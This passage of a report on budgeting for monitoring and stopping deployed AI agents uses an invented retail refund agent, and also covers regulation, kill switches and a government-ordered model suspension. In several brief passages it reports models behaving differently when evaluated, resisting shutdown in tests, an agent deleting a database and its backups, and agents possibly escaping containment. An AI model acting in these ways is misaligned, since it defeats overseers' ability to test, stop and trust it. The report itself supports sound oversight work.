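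Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California and New York rely largely on developers' own reports, so the audits add an outside check, though only once a year.

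None of these laws protects the retailer from a refund agent that misreads a date, but they may help it slightly as a buyer. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. The retailer's system owner could read that report before switching models. It would not cover how the new model handles a late return, and a small update might not come with a report.

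### Which expectations bind

| Regime | Who it covers | Duty after launch | Who answers | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APRA's letter | Australian banks, insurers and pension funds | Continuous monitoring, through to decommissioning | Boards and executives | Guidance, backed by binding standards |
| Singapore's guidelines | All financial institutions | Controls throughout a system's life, by October 2028 | Boards and senior managers | Guidance, from October 2027 |
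| SR 26-2 | US banks, mainly above $30bn of assets; agents excluded | Monitoring in proportion to a model's importance | Staff the bank assigns | Guidance, not enforceable |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI | Monitoring, logs, suspension, incident reports | The deployer | Law, from December 2027 for listed uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI | Data collection for the system's whole life | The provider | Law, from December 2027 for listed uses |
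| California SB 53 | Largest AI developers | Yearly review, risk summaries, incident reports | The developer | Law, since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large AI developers | Incident reports within 72 hours | The developer | Law, from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large AI developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 | The developer | Law, from January 2027 |

Under every regime in the table, regulators expect some work after launch, which is strong evidence that they reject the idea of approval as a one-time event. They disagree much more about who has to do the work. The financial supervisors expect the bank that uses the AI to do it, the American states expect the developer to do it, and the EU divides the duties between developer and user. Other rules add to these expectations, including personal accountability regimes for financial executives and specific requirements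 for stop functions.

The broadest expectations are also the least binding. The guidance from Australia and Singapore covers almost any AI system in a financial firm, whereas the laws apply only to a few sensitive uses or a few developers. Neither covers the refund agent, so nothing in the table requires the retailer to monitor it, though the retailer must still obey consumer law when it refuses a refund.

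Guidance could still matter if someone sued the retailer for negligence, because the claimant's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what careful companies do. Guidance for banks would be weak evidence of what a careful retailer does, but stronger if other retailers had adopted similar controls.

A bank that follows all the guidance still has to decide how much monitoring is enough. APRA asks for monitoring in proportion to how critical the use is, MAS for an approach in proportion to the risk, and the American agencies for rigour that matches a model's importance. None of them says how many cases to check or how much to spend.

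## How much should a company spend on monitoring?

The hypothetical retailer cannot afford to check every decision its refund agent makes. A careful review costs $5 (this and the agent's other figures are invented), because the reviewer must look up the order, read the customer's messages and record any mistake. Reviewing all 2,740 cases a day would cost $5.0m a year, while the agent saves only $3.0m. The retailer therefore has to decide how many cases to check and how much to spend on other ways of finding faults.

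Experts have not settled how to do this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Participants complained that thorough monitoring is expensive and that qualified staff are hard to hire, but the study gives no amounts and leaves open who should monitor a system and how often. The retailer therefore has to work out a budget from its own losses.

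### What the money buys

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring by purpose. A company can check whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has. One activity often serves several purposes. A reviewer who reads a refused claim may find a misread date, a breach of consumer law and a confusing message to the customer. The budget pays for the activities:

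| Activity | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs | Nothing until someone searches them, then every case like a known bad one | Harm outside the systems that keep the logs |
| Automated checks | Broken rules and sudden shifts in totals, within minutes | Wrong decisions that look normal |
| Human review of samples | Any mistake a reviewer can recognise | Rare errors, until one happens to enter the sample |
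| Outcome tracking | Reversed refusals, card disputes, repeat claims | Mistakes that nobody complains about |
| Retesting after a change | Decisions that a new version would make differently | Situations missing from the test cases |
| Investigators | The cause of a fault and how far it spread | Faults that nothing else has flagged |

The other activities depend on logs. The refund agent leaves records in the order system, the payment system and the customer messages, and participants in the NIST workshops said that records scattered like this are hard to use. Engineers can easily attach one case number to all of them while building the agent, but adding it later takes much more work.

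Automated checks are fast, but a check that looks at one case at a time can miss a harmful pattern. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of a $4,800 transfer, which is normal by itself but suggests fraud when it is one of five in a row to the same destination. The retailer's equivalent would be five refunds of $480 to one address, each below the $500 cap. Human reviewers would probably miss the pattern too, because their random sample is unlikely to include two of the five. A program that compares cases across the log could find it. Marín and Chaudhary describe a design for such a program but have not yet tested it experimentally.

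A second AI model can review far more cases than people can, but it needs the record of each step the agent took. David Tepper told McKinsey that when an agent fails, the mistake usually comes several steps before the end, and the last step may hide it. If the refund agent looked up the wrong order, it could still write a polite and consistent refusal, and a model that judged only the refusal would pass it. People also have to check a sample of the second model's verdicts.

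Outcome tracking measures what happened to customers, so it seems the most objective method, but Rao and colleagues warn that the right answers often arrive late, cost money to obtain or never arrive. Refund errors also come to light unevenly, because some customers will complain about a wrong refusal but hardly anyone complains about receiving money by mistake.

### How many cases to check

Suppose a share p of the agent's decisions is wrong, and reviewers check n decisions chosen at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a correct decision, so the chance that reviewers find nothing wrong is:

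(1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.2% of decisions are wrong, 100 checks have an 82% chance of finding no errors, and even 1,000 checks have a 14% chance.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the error rate when a sample is clean. If n checks find no errors, the retailer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate p that would make this result less than 5% likely. The limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. A hundred clean cases put the error rate below about 3%, and 1,500 put it below 0.2%. The same arithmetic explains why the retailer would need 59 clean years to rule out a 5% yearly risk of a systemic fault.

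An agent with a true error rate of 0.2% will rarely produce 1,500 clean cases in a row, so the retailer has to count errors and compare the count with what it expects. At 100 reviews a day, a 30-day month gives 3,000 cases and about six errors. If the retailer investigates whenever a month has 11 or more errors, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 4% of months. If the error rate doubled to 0.4%, the chance of reaching 11 within a month would be 65%, and if it tripled to 0.6%, 97%. Missing a doubling for a month would cost only about $25,000, so the retailer has little reason to pay for a more sensitive test.

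These calculations assume that the sample is random and that reviewers recognise every error in it. A sample of the cases that are easiest to open may leave out the long, confusing ones where the agent does worst. If reviewers notice only half of the wrong decisions, 100 reviews will on average find no more errors than 50 perfect ones. The retailer can measure how many they notice by including decisions it knows are wrong among the cases they review.

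Retesting follows the same formula. Running 6,000 past cases through a new version of the model would cost about $6,000 at the agent's usual $1 a case, plus staff time to review the decisions that changed. If a fault affects one case in 2,000, the test has a 95% chance of including at least one example. That figure holds only if past cases resemble future ones. Rao and colleagues also note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so a model could behave better in a test than with real customers. A random sample of finished cases avoids this problem because the agent has already made its decisions.

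### Where extra reviews stop paying

The business case budgets $0.6m a year for maintenance and basic monitoring. This pays for checks in occasional batches, so a systemic fault could run for 24 days before anyone acted on the results. For about $0.18m more a year, the retailer could add 100 reviews a day and read the results the same day. APRA found this kind of continuous checking at few Australian firms. If a fault made every case wrong, reviewers would notice on the first day, and the retailer might need one more day to halt the agent.

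Cutting the time to stop a systemic fault from 24 days to 2 reduces its cost from $10m to about $0.82m. If the fault has a 5% chance of occurring each year, the expected yearly cost falls from $0.5m to $0.04m. After paying for the reviews, the retailer is about $0.28m a year better off, and the agent's net present value over four years rises from −$0.10m to about +$0.78m. Counting this fault alone, the reviews save more than they cost as long as its yearly chance is above about 2%.

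But the retailer would notice that every case is wrong just as quickly with ten reviews a day as with 100. Ten a day would cost about $18,000 a year, and the net present value would then be about +$1.30m. Most of the benefit comes from checking every day. The other 90 reviews are worth paying for only if they find faults that affect fewer cases.

Suppose a model update causes the agent to sometimes pay the refund and close the case without telling the safety staff when a customer reports that a broken appliance has injured someone. The agent makes this mistake in 0.05% of all cases, or about 1.4 a day, and each one costs the retailer an average of $50,000 in later claims. The $500 cap on refunds does not prevent it. One such case in the sample is enough to raise the alarm.

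| Reviews a day (all figures invented) | Cost a year | Average time to find the fault | Average loss by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | $0.09m | 40.5 days | $2.77m |
| 100 | $0.18m | 20.5 days | $1.40m |
| 200 | $0.37m | 10.5 days | $0.72m |
| 300 | $0.55m | 7.2 days | $0.49m |
| 600 | $1.10m | 3.9 days | $0.26m |

Going from 100 reviews a day to 300 saves about $0.91m per fault and costs $0.365m more a year, so it pays for itself if such faults occur more than about 0.4 times a year. Most of the saving comes from the first 100 extra reviews. Going from 100 to 200 pays for itself if there are more than about 0.27 faults a year, but going from 200 to 300 does so only above 0.8. A retailer that expected one such fault every two years should therefore stop at about 200.

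The losses in the table hardly depend on how common a fault is, unless it is so common that it shows up in the first day's sample. At 100 reviews a day the retailer checks one case in 27, so about 27 wrong cases will occur, on average, before one of them enters the sample. At $50,000 each, they cost about $1.4m. If the fault were half as common, it would take twice as long to find but do half as much damage each day, so the total would hardly change. The retailer can therefore estimate the loss from a new fault without knowing how common it will be, which nobody knows in advance.

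It also gives a rough formula for the cheapest number of daily reviews:

n = √(f × V × L ÷ 365c)

In this formula, f is the number of such faults a year, V the number of cases a day, L the loss on each wrong case and c the cost of a review. At the number of reviews it gives, the yearly cost of reviews equals the yearly loss from faults not yet detected. For one fault every two years, that number is about 190 a day. The retailer would be guessing at f, but the square root reduces the effect of a bad guess. If the true frequency is four times the estimate, the right number of reviews only doubles.

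Targeting the review at particular kinds of cases can cost much less than reviewing more cases. If 2% of customers mention an injury, reviewing all 55 of those cases each day would cost about $0.1m a year and find the fault within a day or two. But someone has to think of looking for injuries first. A sensible budget therefore covers close review of the cases where mistakes would cost the most, plus a random sample to look for faults nobody has anticipated.

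### The Gordon-Loeb limit

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a well-known model of security spending in 2002. As *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains it, v is the chance of a breach under current conditions, L is the loss if one happens, and z is the extra amount the company spends on protection. The chance of a breach after that spending is s(z, v). The company chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

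[v − s(z, v)] × L − z

For both of the functions that Gordon and Loeb proposed for the breach probability s, the optimal security investment z is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL, according to *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025).

A simple case shows where the 37% comes from. Suppose each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so that s = v × e^(−kz), where k measures how well the spending works. The best amount to spend, z, is then ln(kvL) ÷ k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(y) ÷ y, where y = kvL, and it reaches its maximum of 1/e, or about 37%, when y equals e. If the protection works so badly that y is below 1, the company should buy none, and if it works extremely well, a little is enough.

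Monitoring usually shortens a fault instead of preventing it, but the limit still applies if spending reduces the expected loss in a similar way. The refund agent's expected loss from systemic faults is $0.5m a year, so the retailer should spend no more than about $184,000 a year on reducing it. The 100 daily reviews cost $182,500 a year, just under the limit, though ten a day would be enough for this fault. A company that treated the 37% limit as a target could therefore waste a lot of money.

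Researchers disagree about how general the limit is. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) credits Baryshnikov with a 2012 proof that it holds in full generality, while *SECAdvisor* (2023) cites a counterexample. Both can be right only if they make different assumptions about how spending reduces risk. The limit could fail when a protection works only if bought whole. For example, a logging system that costs $0.3m a year, is useless half-built and would eliminate a $0.5m expected loss is worth buying, even though it costs 60% of the loss.

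Several other assumptions fit AI agents poorly. *'Context, Content, Process' Approach to Align Information Security Investments* (2015) describes the model as covering one asset, one period and a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. But several agents may share one fault, the AI model behind an agent may change every few months, and a $10m loss could matter to the retailer far more than its expected cost suggests. The spending model also leaves out people who adapt to the defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that the best level of spending can rise as high as the full potential loss. This matters for a refund agent because dishonest customers will keep trying different stories until one works.

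The original model includes only the company's own losses. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* summarises a later extension in which Gordon and colleagues add harm to outsiders and raise the limit by up to 37% of that harm. For the retailer, outsiders include customers whose valid claims the agent refuses.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows v, the yearly chance of a systemic fault. If v is 2%, the limit is about $74,000, and if it is 10%, about $368,000. The model is most useful for challenging a large spending request to guard against one familiar fault, but it cannot set the whole budget.

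### When reviewers fall behind

A company can pay for reviews that people no longer do properly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. The company roughly reached the goal ten months later.

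By then it was handling 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that people commented on also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment.

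The study does not show that this did any harm. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier human review added little, or the automated reviewers were good enough to replace it. But these measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, as He and colleagues point out. They studied one company that was keen on AI and put no limit on what developers could spend on it, so its volume of changes may have grown unusually fast.

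Limited review could harm refund decisions more than code, because no program can establish whether a parcel arrived broken. Reid and colleagues call software an exception among the tasks agents do, because programs can test its output and errors surface quickly.

The company tracked the number of completed changes, which did not show what was happening to its reviews. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. The retailer could record the time spent on each review and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. At ten minutes each, 100 reviews a day take almost 17 hours, which is work for two or three people. One person could not spend ten minutes on each review, but the retailer's report would still show 100 completed reviews.

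The retailer also cannot assume that automated monitors will make up the difference. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### The incentive not to know

A company that learns of a fault through monitoring has to act on it. This gives companies a legal reason to monitor less closely, as Reed and colleagues pointed out, but there are financial and personal reasons too.

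When a systemic fault costs the retailer money, the loss grows each day that the fault goes unnoticed, so the retailer has a reason to look for it. The temptation not to look is much stronger when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 1,000 valid claims a year, worth $150 each, and those customers give up. The retailer keeps $150,000 that it owes them. If it looks for wrong refusals, it has to pay reviewers and then repay the customers. This is a good reason to set a minimum number of refusals in every sample instead of leaving the choice to the department that made the refusals.

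Managers have private reasons to cut monitoring, even when it benefits the company. The head of customer service could cut the 100 daily reviews and report a saving of $0.18m a year. A systemic fault would probably not occur for several years, so the cut would look wise. The reported number of errors would also fall, because nobody would be finding them. A successor who restored the reviews would find more errors and so appear to have made the agent worse.

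Suppliers have similar incentives. In workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants complained that companies have little reason to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. The retailer may also be reluctant to ask its supplier for this information, since learning of a weakness would give the retailer something to fix before launch.

The retailer can weaken these incentives by deciding in advance how it will respond to faults. For example, it could write down that if reviewers find a wrong refusal, the system owner must search for similar cases within five working days and repay those customers. It should judge the owner on how quickly staff find and repair faults, not on how few they report.

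None of the evidence here measures how often companies avoid monitoring for these reasons. Many probably do too little because they have never worked out what it would be worth, or because they cannot find the staff. A finance director can fix the first problem with a short calculation. Deliberate ignorance is harder to fix because the person who benefits from it often controls the budget.

### Who should control the budget

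The system owner is the obvious person to run the daily checks. The head of customer service, for example, knows the refund policy, employs people who can judge a claim, and has to correct whatever they find. But she also has savings targets to meet, and monitoring is easier to cut than the staff who answer the phones. If she controls the whole monitoring budget, she may be able to leave a departing reviewer's post unfilled without anyone objecting.

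Conversely, a risk function given the whole budget has a reason to ask for too many checks, because its staff would be blamed for missing a fault but would not bear the cost of unnecessary checks. They also know less about refunds. The IT department can look after logs and retesting, but its staff are badly placed to judge whether a customer deserved a refund.

It works better to divide the decision between the risk function and the system owner. The risk function sets a minimum, such as 100 random reviews a day, including at least 30 refusals, and the system owner pays for it out of the money the agent saves. The owner can add checks but needs the risk function's agreement to remove any. If the two disagree, the chief operating officer or the board's audit committee decides. The risk function repeats ten of the reviews each day without seeing the first reviewer's verdict, which costs about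 $18,000 a year. The company reports any monitoring money left at the end of a quarter to the board as work not done.

Someone also has to be responsible for the measurements. Tepper told McKinsey that leaving this unclear is the most common organisational mistake he sees, and he advises companies to choose one owner explicitly. At the retailer, a single person should decide what counts as a wrong case and keep the definition the same from quarter to quarter. Otherwise the error rate could fall just because customer service changed the definition.

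### Volume, authority and change

A company's monitoring budget should grow more slowly than the number of cases its agent handles. A fixed share of the agent's running cost is a simple budget to set, but it rises in step with the number of cases and usually gives the wrong amount. The number of reviews needed to estimate an error rate hardly depends on volume. A sample of 1,500 cases with no errors puts the rate below 0.2% whether the agent handles one million cases a year or ten million. The budget should still grow somewhat because higher volume makes each day of a fault more expensive. The square-root formula justifies about twice as many reviews for four times as many cases.

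A company's monitoring budget should grow more with the variety of an agent's work than with its volume. Suppose the retailer also lets the agent handle warranty claims, which make up 1% of its cases. A random sample of 100 cases a day would include about one warranty claim. If the retailer found no errors in the 30 claims sampled over a month, it could conclude only that the error rate on warranty claims was probably below 10%. It needs a separate sample for each kind of work in which the agent could fail differently.

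The budget should also rise temporarily after a change. If the retailer checks 300 cases a day for the first two weeks after a model update or a new refund policy, it has an 88% chance of finding the injury fault in that time, compared with 50% at the usual 100 a day. The extra reviews cost $14,000 per change, or $84,000 a year for six changes, which is less than a quarter of the cost of 300 reviews a day all year. This works only if the supplier tells the retailer about its updates, and it will not help with faults that develop gradually.

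Giving an agent more authority raises the cost of a single mistake. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) makes the general point that potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task. If the retailer raised the agent's payment limit from $500 to $5,000 and the cost of a typical mistake also rose tenfold, it would need about three times as many reviews under the formula. The retailer should include the cost of those reviews when it decides whether to raise the limit, because saving $100,000 a year in clerks' time is not worthwhile if the agent then needs another $365,000 of monitoring.

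Beyond a certain point, more reviews are a poor use of money. The retailer can usually recover from two days of wrong refunds, but reviewing a sample of actions cannot protect order records that an agent could delete in seconds. For that risk, the money is better spent on narrower permissions and protected backups.

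## Can the company stop the system, and what happens when it does?

Monitoring saves money only if somebody acts on its findings. Once reviewers discover that the hypothetical retailer's refund agent is getting every case wrong, each further day it runs costs about $411,000 (all figures in this example are invented). Someone has to decide whether to stop all or part of the agent, and someone else has to handle the 2,740 cases that arrive the next day.

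An emergency control of this kind is usually called a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that refineries and chemical plants use them widely. It describes possible switches for AI at many levels, from the chips that run a model to the network connections it uses, and warns that whoever controls a switch may not own the system. The retailer can cancel its agent's login without asking anyone, but only the supplier can turn off the underlying model, and that would stop other customers' agents too.

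### Six ways to stop an agent

| Action | What it stops | What continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowing permissions | Actions outside the new limits | Mistakes inside them |
| Pausing new work | New cases | Cases the agent has already started |
| Halting mid-task | The agent's current work | Queued payments; half-finished cases |
| Revoking credentials | Access to a system, such as payments | The agent's other work; copies with their own logins |
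| Reversing past actions | Some of the harm already done | The fault itself, unless someone also stops the agent |
| Decommissioning | The agent, for good | Customers' claims about its old decisions |

Narrowing permissions is the mildest step. The retailer could cut the agent's refund limit from $500 to $50 if it is making wrong payments, or have it pass every refusal to a clerk if it is wrongly refusing refunds.

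If the retailer pauses new work, the agent finishes the cases it has open. That keeps the records tidy, but during a systemic fault the agent also finishes those cases wrongly. This matters little if each case takes a minute, but much more if tasks last for days.

If the company halts the agent after it has refunded a customer but before it has closed the case, a clerk who picks up the case may issue a second refund. Engineers can prevent this by making the payment system reject a second refund on the same item.

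Revoking the agent's login to the payment system may not stop refunds it has already approved. If refunds leave in a nightly batch, one approved at noon could still go out at midnight. If the agent sends email through a different login, it can keep promising refunds that it can no longer pay. Another team may also have copied the agent. If the warehouse uses a copy to process returned stock, that copy would misread dates in the same way, and it would keep running because it has its own login. One practitioner whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Almost all of their interviewees wanted an inventory of agents, and some wanted a map of which agents and tools connect to which.

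Reversing past actions is a separate and slower job. The retailer can pay the customers it wrongly refused if its logs identify them. Recovering $150 from each of several thousand people paid by mistake would take a lot of staff time and annoy many of those people, so the retailer might write off much of the money.

Decommissioning the agent also affects whatever depended on it. If the stock system uses the agent's case notes to count broken goods, it will stop counting them, and the retailer may order too few replacements. The retailer also has to keep the agent's logs for as long as customers can dispute the agent's decisions.

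After any of these steps, someone should confirm that the harm has stopped. For the refund agent, this means watching the payment log for an hour and checking what the bank received that night.

### Detecting, deciding and halting

Suppose the company originally took 22 days to detect the refund agent's fault, two days to decide what to do, and 40 minutes to turn off payments, for a total time to stop of about 24 days.

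| Systemic fault (all figures invented) | Occasional checks | Daily checks | Daily checks, and the owner may pause at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting | 22 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Deciding | 2 days | 1 day | 1 hour |
| Halting | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Cost of the fault | $10m | $0.8m | $0.4m |

A faster switch would save the retailer almost nothing, because 40 minutes of the fault cost only about $11,000. Once daily checks are in place, the largest avoidable loss comes from the day managers spend deciding whether to pause the agent. The retailer can prevent most of that loss by settling in advance who may pause it and on what evidence. At Knight Capital, each minute cost about $10m, so a slow switch would have been ruinous.

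### How sure does the company need to be?

Staff usually have to decide before they know whether a fault is real. If they pause the agent needlessly and clerks take over, the retailer loses the $3 that the agent saves on each case, or $8,220 a day. If they leave a real systemic fault running, it loses $150 a case, or $411,000 a day. Let p be the chance that the fault is real, c the cost of pausing for each case and L the loss on each wrong case. Pausing is cheaper when:

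p > c ÷ L

With c at $3 and L at $150, the threshold is 2%. The number of cases cancels out, so the threshold is the same at Christmas as in a quiet week. Because it is so low, staff who wait until they are fairly sure will act far too late.

Now suppose the retailer has dismissed its clerks and nobody can take over. Customers wait, complain, dispute the charge with their card company or shop elsewhere, which costs the retailer an average of $50 for each unhandled case. A day's pause then costs $137,000, and the threshold rises to 33%. If clerks can handle half the cases, the threshold is about 18%.

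These thresholds show how reliable an alarm has to be. Suppose an alarm always goes off during a systemic fault and goes off falsely once a year. If the yearly chance of a fault is 5%, about one alarm in 21 (5%) is real. A 5% chance of a real fault justifies an immediate pause if clerks can take over, but not a day-long pause if they cannot. If the alarm goes off falsely once a month, only about one in 240 is real, so staff should look at some cases before pausing the system.

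A reviewer can check three recent decisions in half an hour. Three wrong decisions in a row would be practically impossible at the normal error rate of 0.2%. With the better alarm, the retailer should pause the agent during the check. Few customers will notice the delay, even without a fallback.

A fault that affects only some cases calls for a narrower stop. If the agent misreads dates on a tenth of its cases, the fault costs $41,100 a day. Without a fallback, pausing the whole agent would cost over three times as much as the fault, so the retailer should not do it even when certain that the fault is real. Pausing only the affected tenth brings the threshold for acting back to a 33% chance that the fault is real, or 2% if clerks can take over. Feldgoise and colleagues similarly advise looking for the least disruptive intervention that will halt an incident. A partial pause is possible only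 if the retailer can identify the affected cases and separate them from the rest.

### Keeping people who can do the work

If a company dismisses everyone who used to do an agent's work, stopping the agent becomes more expensive, so the company has to tolerate more doubt about whether it is working. The option to abandon the agent also loses much of its value. The business case records the dismissals as savings but does not count these effects as costs.

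The company needs staff who are in practice, not just enough of them. Refund policies change, and a clerk who last settled a claim two years ago may not know the current policy or remember how to use the payment screen. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were similarly out of practice at flying manually.

Suppose the retailer permanently sends 5% of refund cases to people and rotates 40 customer service staff through the work. Each settles about 24 cases a week, which is enough to stay in practice. In an emergency, all 40 could put aside their other work, and if each settled 34 cases a day, they would cover half the load. This arrangement costs about $150,000 a year, because each case costs $3 more to settle than it would with the agent. It reduces the cost of a day without the agent from $137,000 to about $73,000, so it pays for itself if the agent is unavailable for more than about 2.3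 days a year.

That is a quarter of the $0.6m the agent yields each year, and a retailer that expected very few interruptions might reasonably decline to pay it. But the 5% also lets the company keep comparing clerks' errors with the agent's, if it chooses the cases at random.

### Stop rules for trading and for high-risk AI

Trading firms have had legal duties of this kind for much longer than companies that use AI agents have. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, covers investment firms that trade using algorithms. Article 12 requires "kill functionality", meaning that a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

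ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets supervisor, allows a firm to use a mixture of switches and procedures rather than a single switch, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset. It also suggests gradual procedures where a sudden stop could disrupt the market. The retailer could adopt the same standard. It may need separate switches for payments, email and the warehouse's copy, but the person in charge should not need three departments' agreement to use them.

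RTS 6 also requires that compliance staff can always contact someone who can use the kill function, or have direct access to it themselves. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge traders, and the firm must keep staff skills up to date through continuous training.

The firm must assess its algorithms, governance and continuity arrangements every year. The risk function writes the report, internal audit checks it if the firm has such a department, senior managers approve it, and the firm must correct any deficiencies. The assessment includes stress tests of both the algorithms and the kill function at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. An equivalent test for the retailer would check whether clerks could take over at twice the volume of its busiest recent day.

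The American Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, puts more weight on blocking bad orders before they reach the market. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that a broker must keep its risk controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The broker must also review them at least once a year and fix problems promptly. According to the SEC, the controls must restrict trading systems to authorised people and send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, asks firms whether they test these controls and how the results support the chief executive's yearly certification.

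Knight Capital lost over $460m while this rule was in force, so a legal duty does not guarantee that a company can stop its system. The requirement of direct control is still worth copying, because a retailer that has to telephone its AI supplier to halt its own agent depends on the supplier's staff answering.

Rules for algorithmic trading fit AI agents imperfectly. A trading algorithm acts through orders, and a firm can cancel an order that nobody has accepted yet. An agent may send emails, change records and make payments within the same task, and the firm needs a separate way to stop each of these. Yearly reviews are also too infrequent for a system whose model may change every few months.

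Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Like the deployers' duties in Article 26, this requirement does not apply yet and probably won't cover the refund agent, but the idea of a safe state is still useful. For the refund agent, a safe state could mean that no customer has a half-paid refund, clerks can see every open case, and customers know that a person will reply.

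Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's oversight duties poorly suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. A stop button helps only if someone notices that the system needs to be stopped.

### Are kill switches enough for agents?

Critics have good reasons to doubt kill switches. Jane Smith writes in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* (2026), "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." An agent can do something irreversible before anybody reacts, as when one reportedly deleted PocketOS's database and backups in nine seconds. It can also start processes in other systems that continue after it stops. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees worried that a company's agent might deal with an outside agent connected to a fourth or fifth party. They also feared agents that keep giving themselves tasks with no clear owner to stop them. Some AI models have resisted shutdown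 in tests, which is another reason to put the switch where the model cannot reach it.

Defenders of emergency stops mostly agree that a switch is not enough by itself. Hemingway (2026), in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?*, calls the term "kill switch" misleading and recommends keeping controls outside the agent's reasoning, designing for rapid intervention and keeping detailed event logs. Holt, in *Chatbot-only governance is over*, an article for Britain's professional institute for IT, combines rapid shutdown with identity controls, human approval and monitoring while the agent works.

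Delaying some irreversible actions can give the company time to cancel them. If the payment system held every refund for 24 hours, reviewers who found a fault within that time could cancel the wrong payments before they went out, as a trading firm cancels unexecuted orders. The hold would not prevent wrong refusals, but the retailer can correct those by paying later. Customers would wait a day longer for their money, so the retailer might hold only refunds above $100. A database can similarly keep deleted records for 30 days, as long as the agent does not have permission to erase them sooner.

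Software has to make the first decision when a fault develops too fast for people to respond. The payment system could automatically stop payments when refunds in an hour reach three times the usual total. This protects against a sudden surge in payments, but not against a fault that leaves the total unchanged.

Linked systems are harder to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues note that stopping an agent that has escaped its contained environment may require several broader switches and more coordination, and that broader switches do more collateral damage. Even without an escape, once the refund agent has passed a task to a delivery company's agent, the retailer can ask that company to stop but cannot make it stop quickly. The practical answer is to restrict which outside systems an agent can pass work to. Layered limits therefore work well for a refund agent with one payment system and a $500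 cap, but they are much less convincing for an agent that can change code on many servers or make agreements with other companies' agents.

### When someone else stops the model

A company can also lose access to an agent that works properly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and forced the company to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the government's letter gave no details.

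The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had announced Fable 5 would be available worldwide on 1 July. Customers had been without it for 19 days. An outage of that length would cost the retailer about $156,000 if clerks could handle every refund, and about $2.6m if nobody could.

Most customers seem to have coped easily, mainly because they had barely begun to use the models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days earlier, and Forrester's *Total Recall* judged that most companies had not yet meaningfully built it into their products. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its Copilot coding tools on the day of the order but kept older Claude models, including Opus 4.8, available.

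Security teams complained more. Some had been using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in software and test their defences, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). An older model was a poor replacement because it lacked the capability that made the suspended models worth using. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban.

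These accounts date from the first days of the suspension and give no figure for customers' losses. They show that companies can easily give up a model they have used for three days, but not how a company would manage without one that had handled its refunds for two years.

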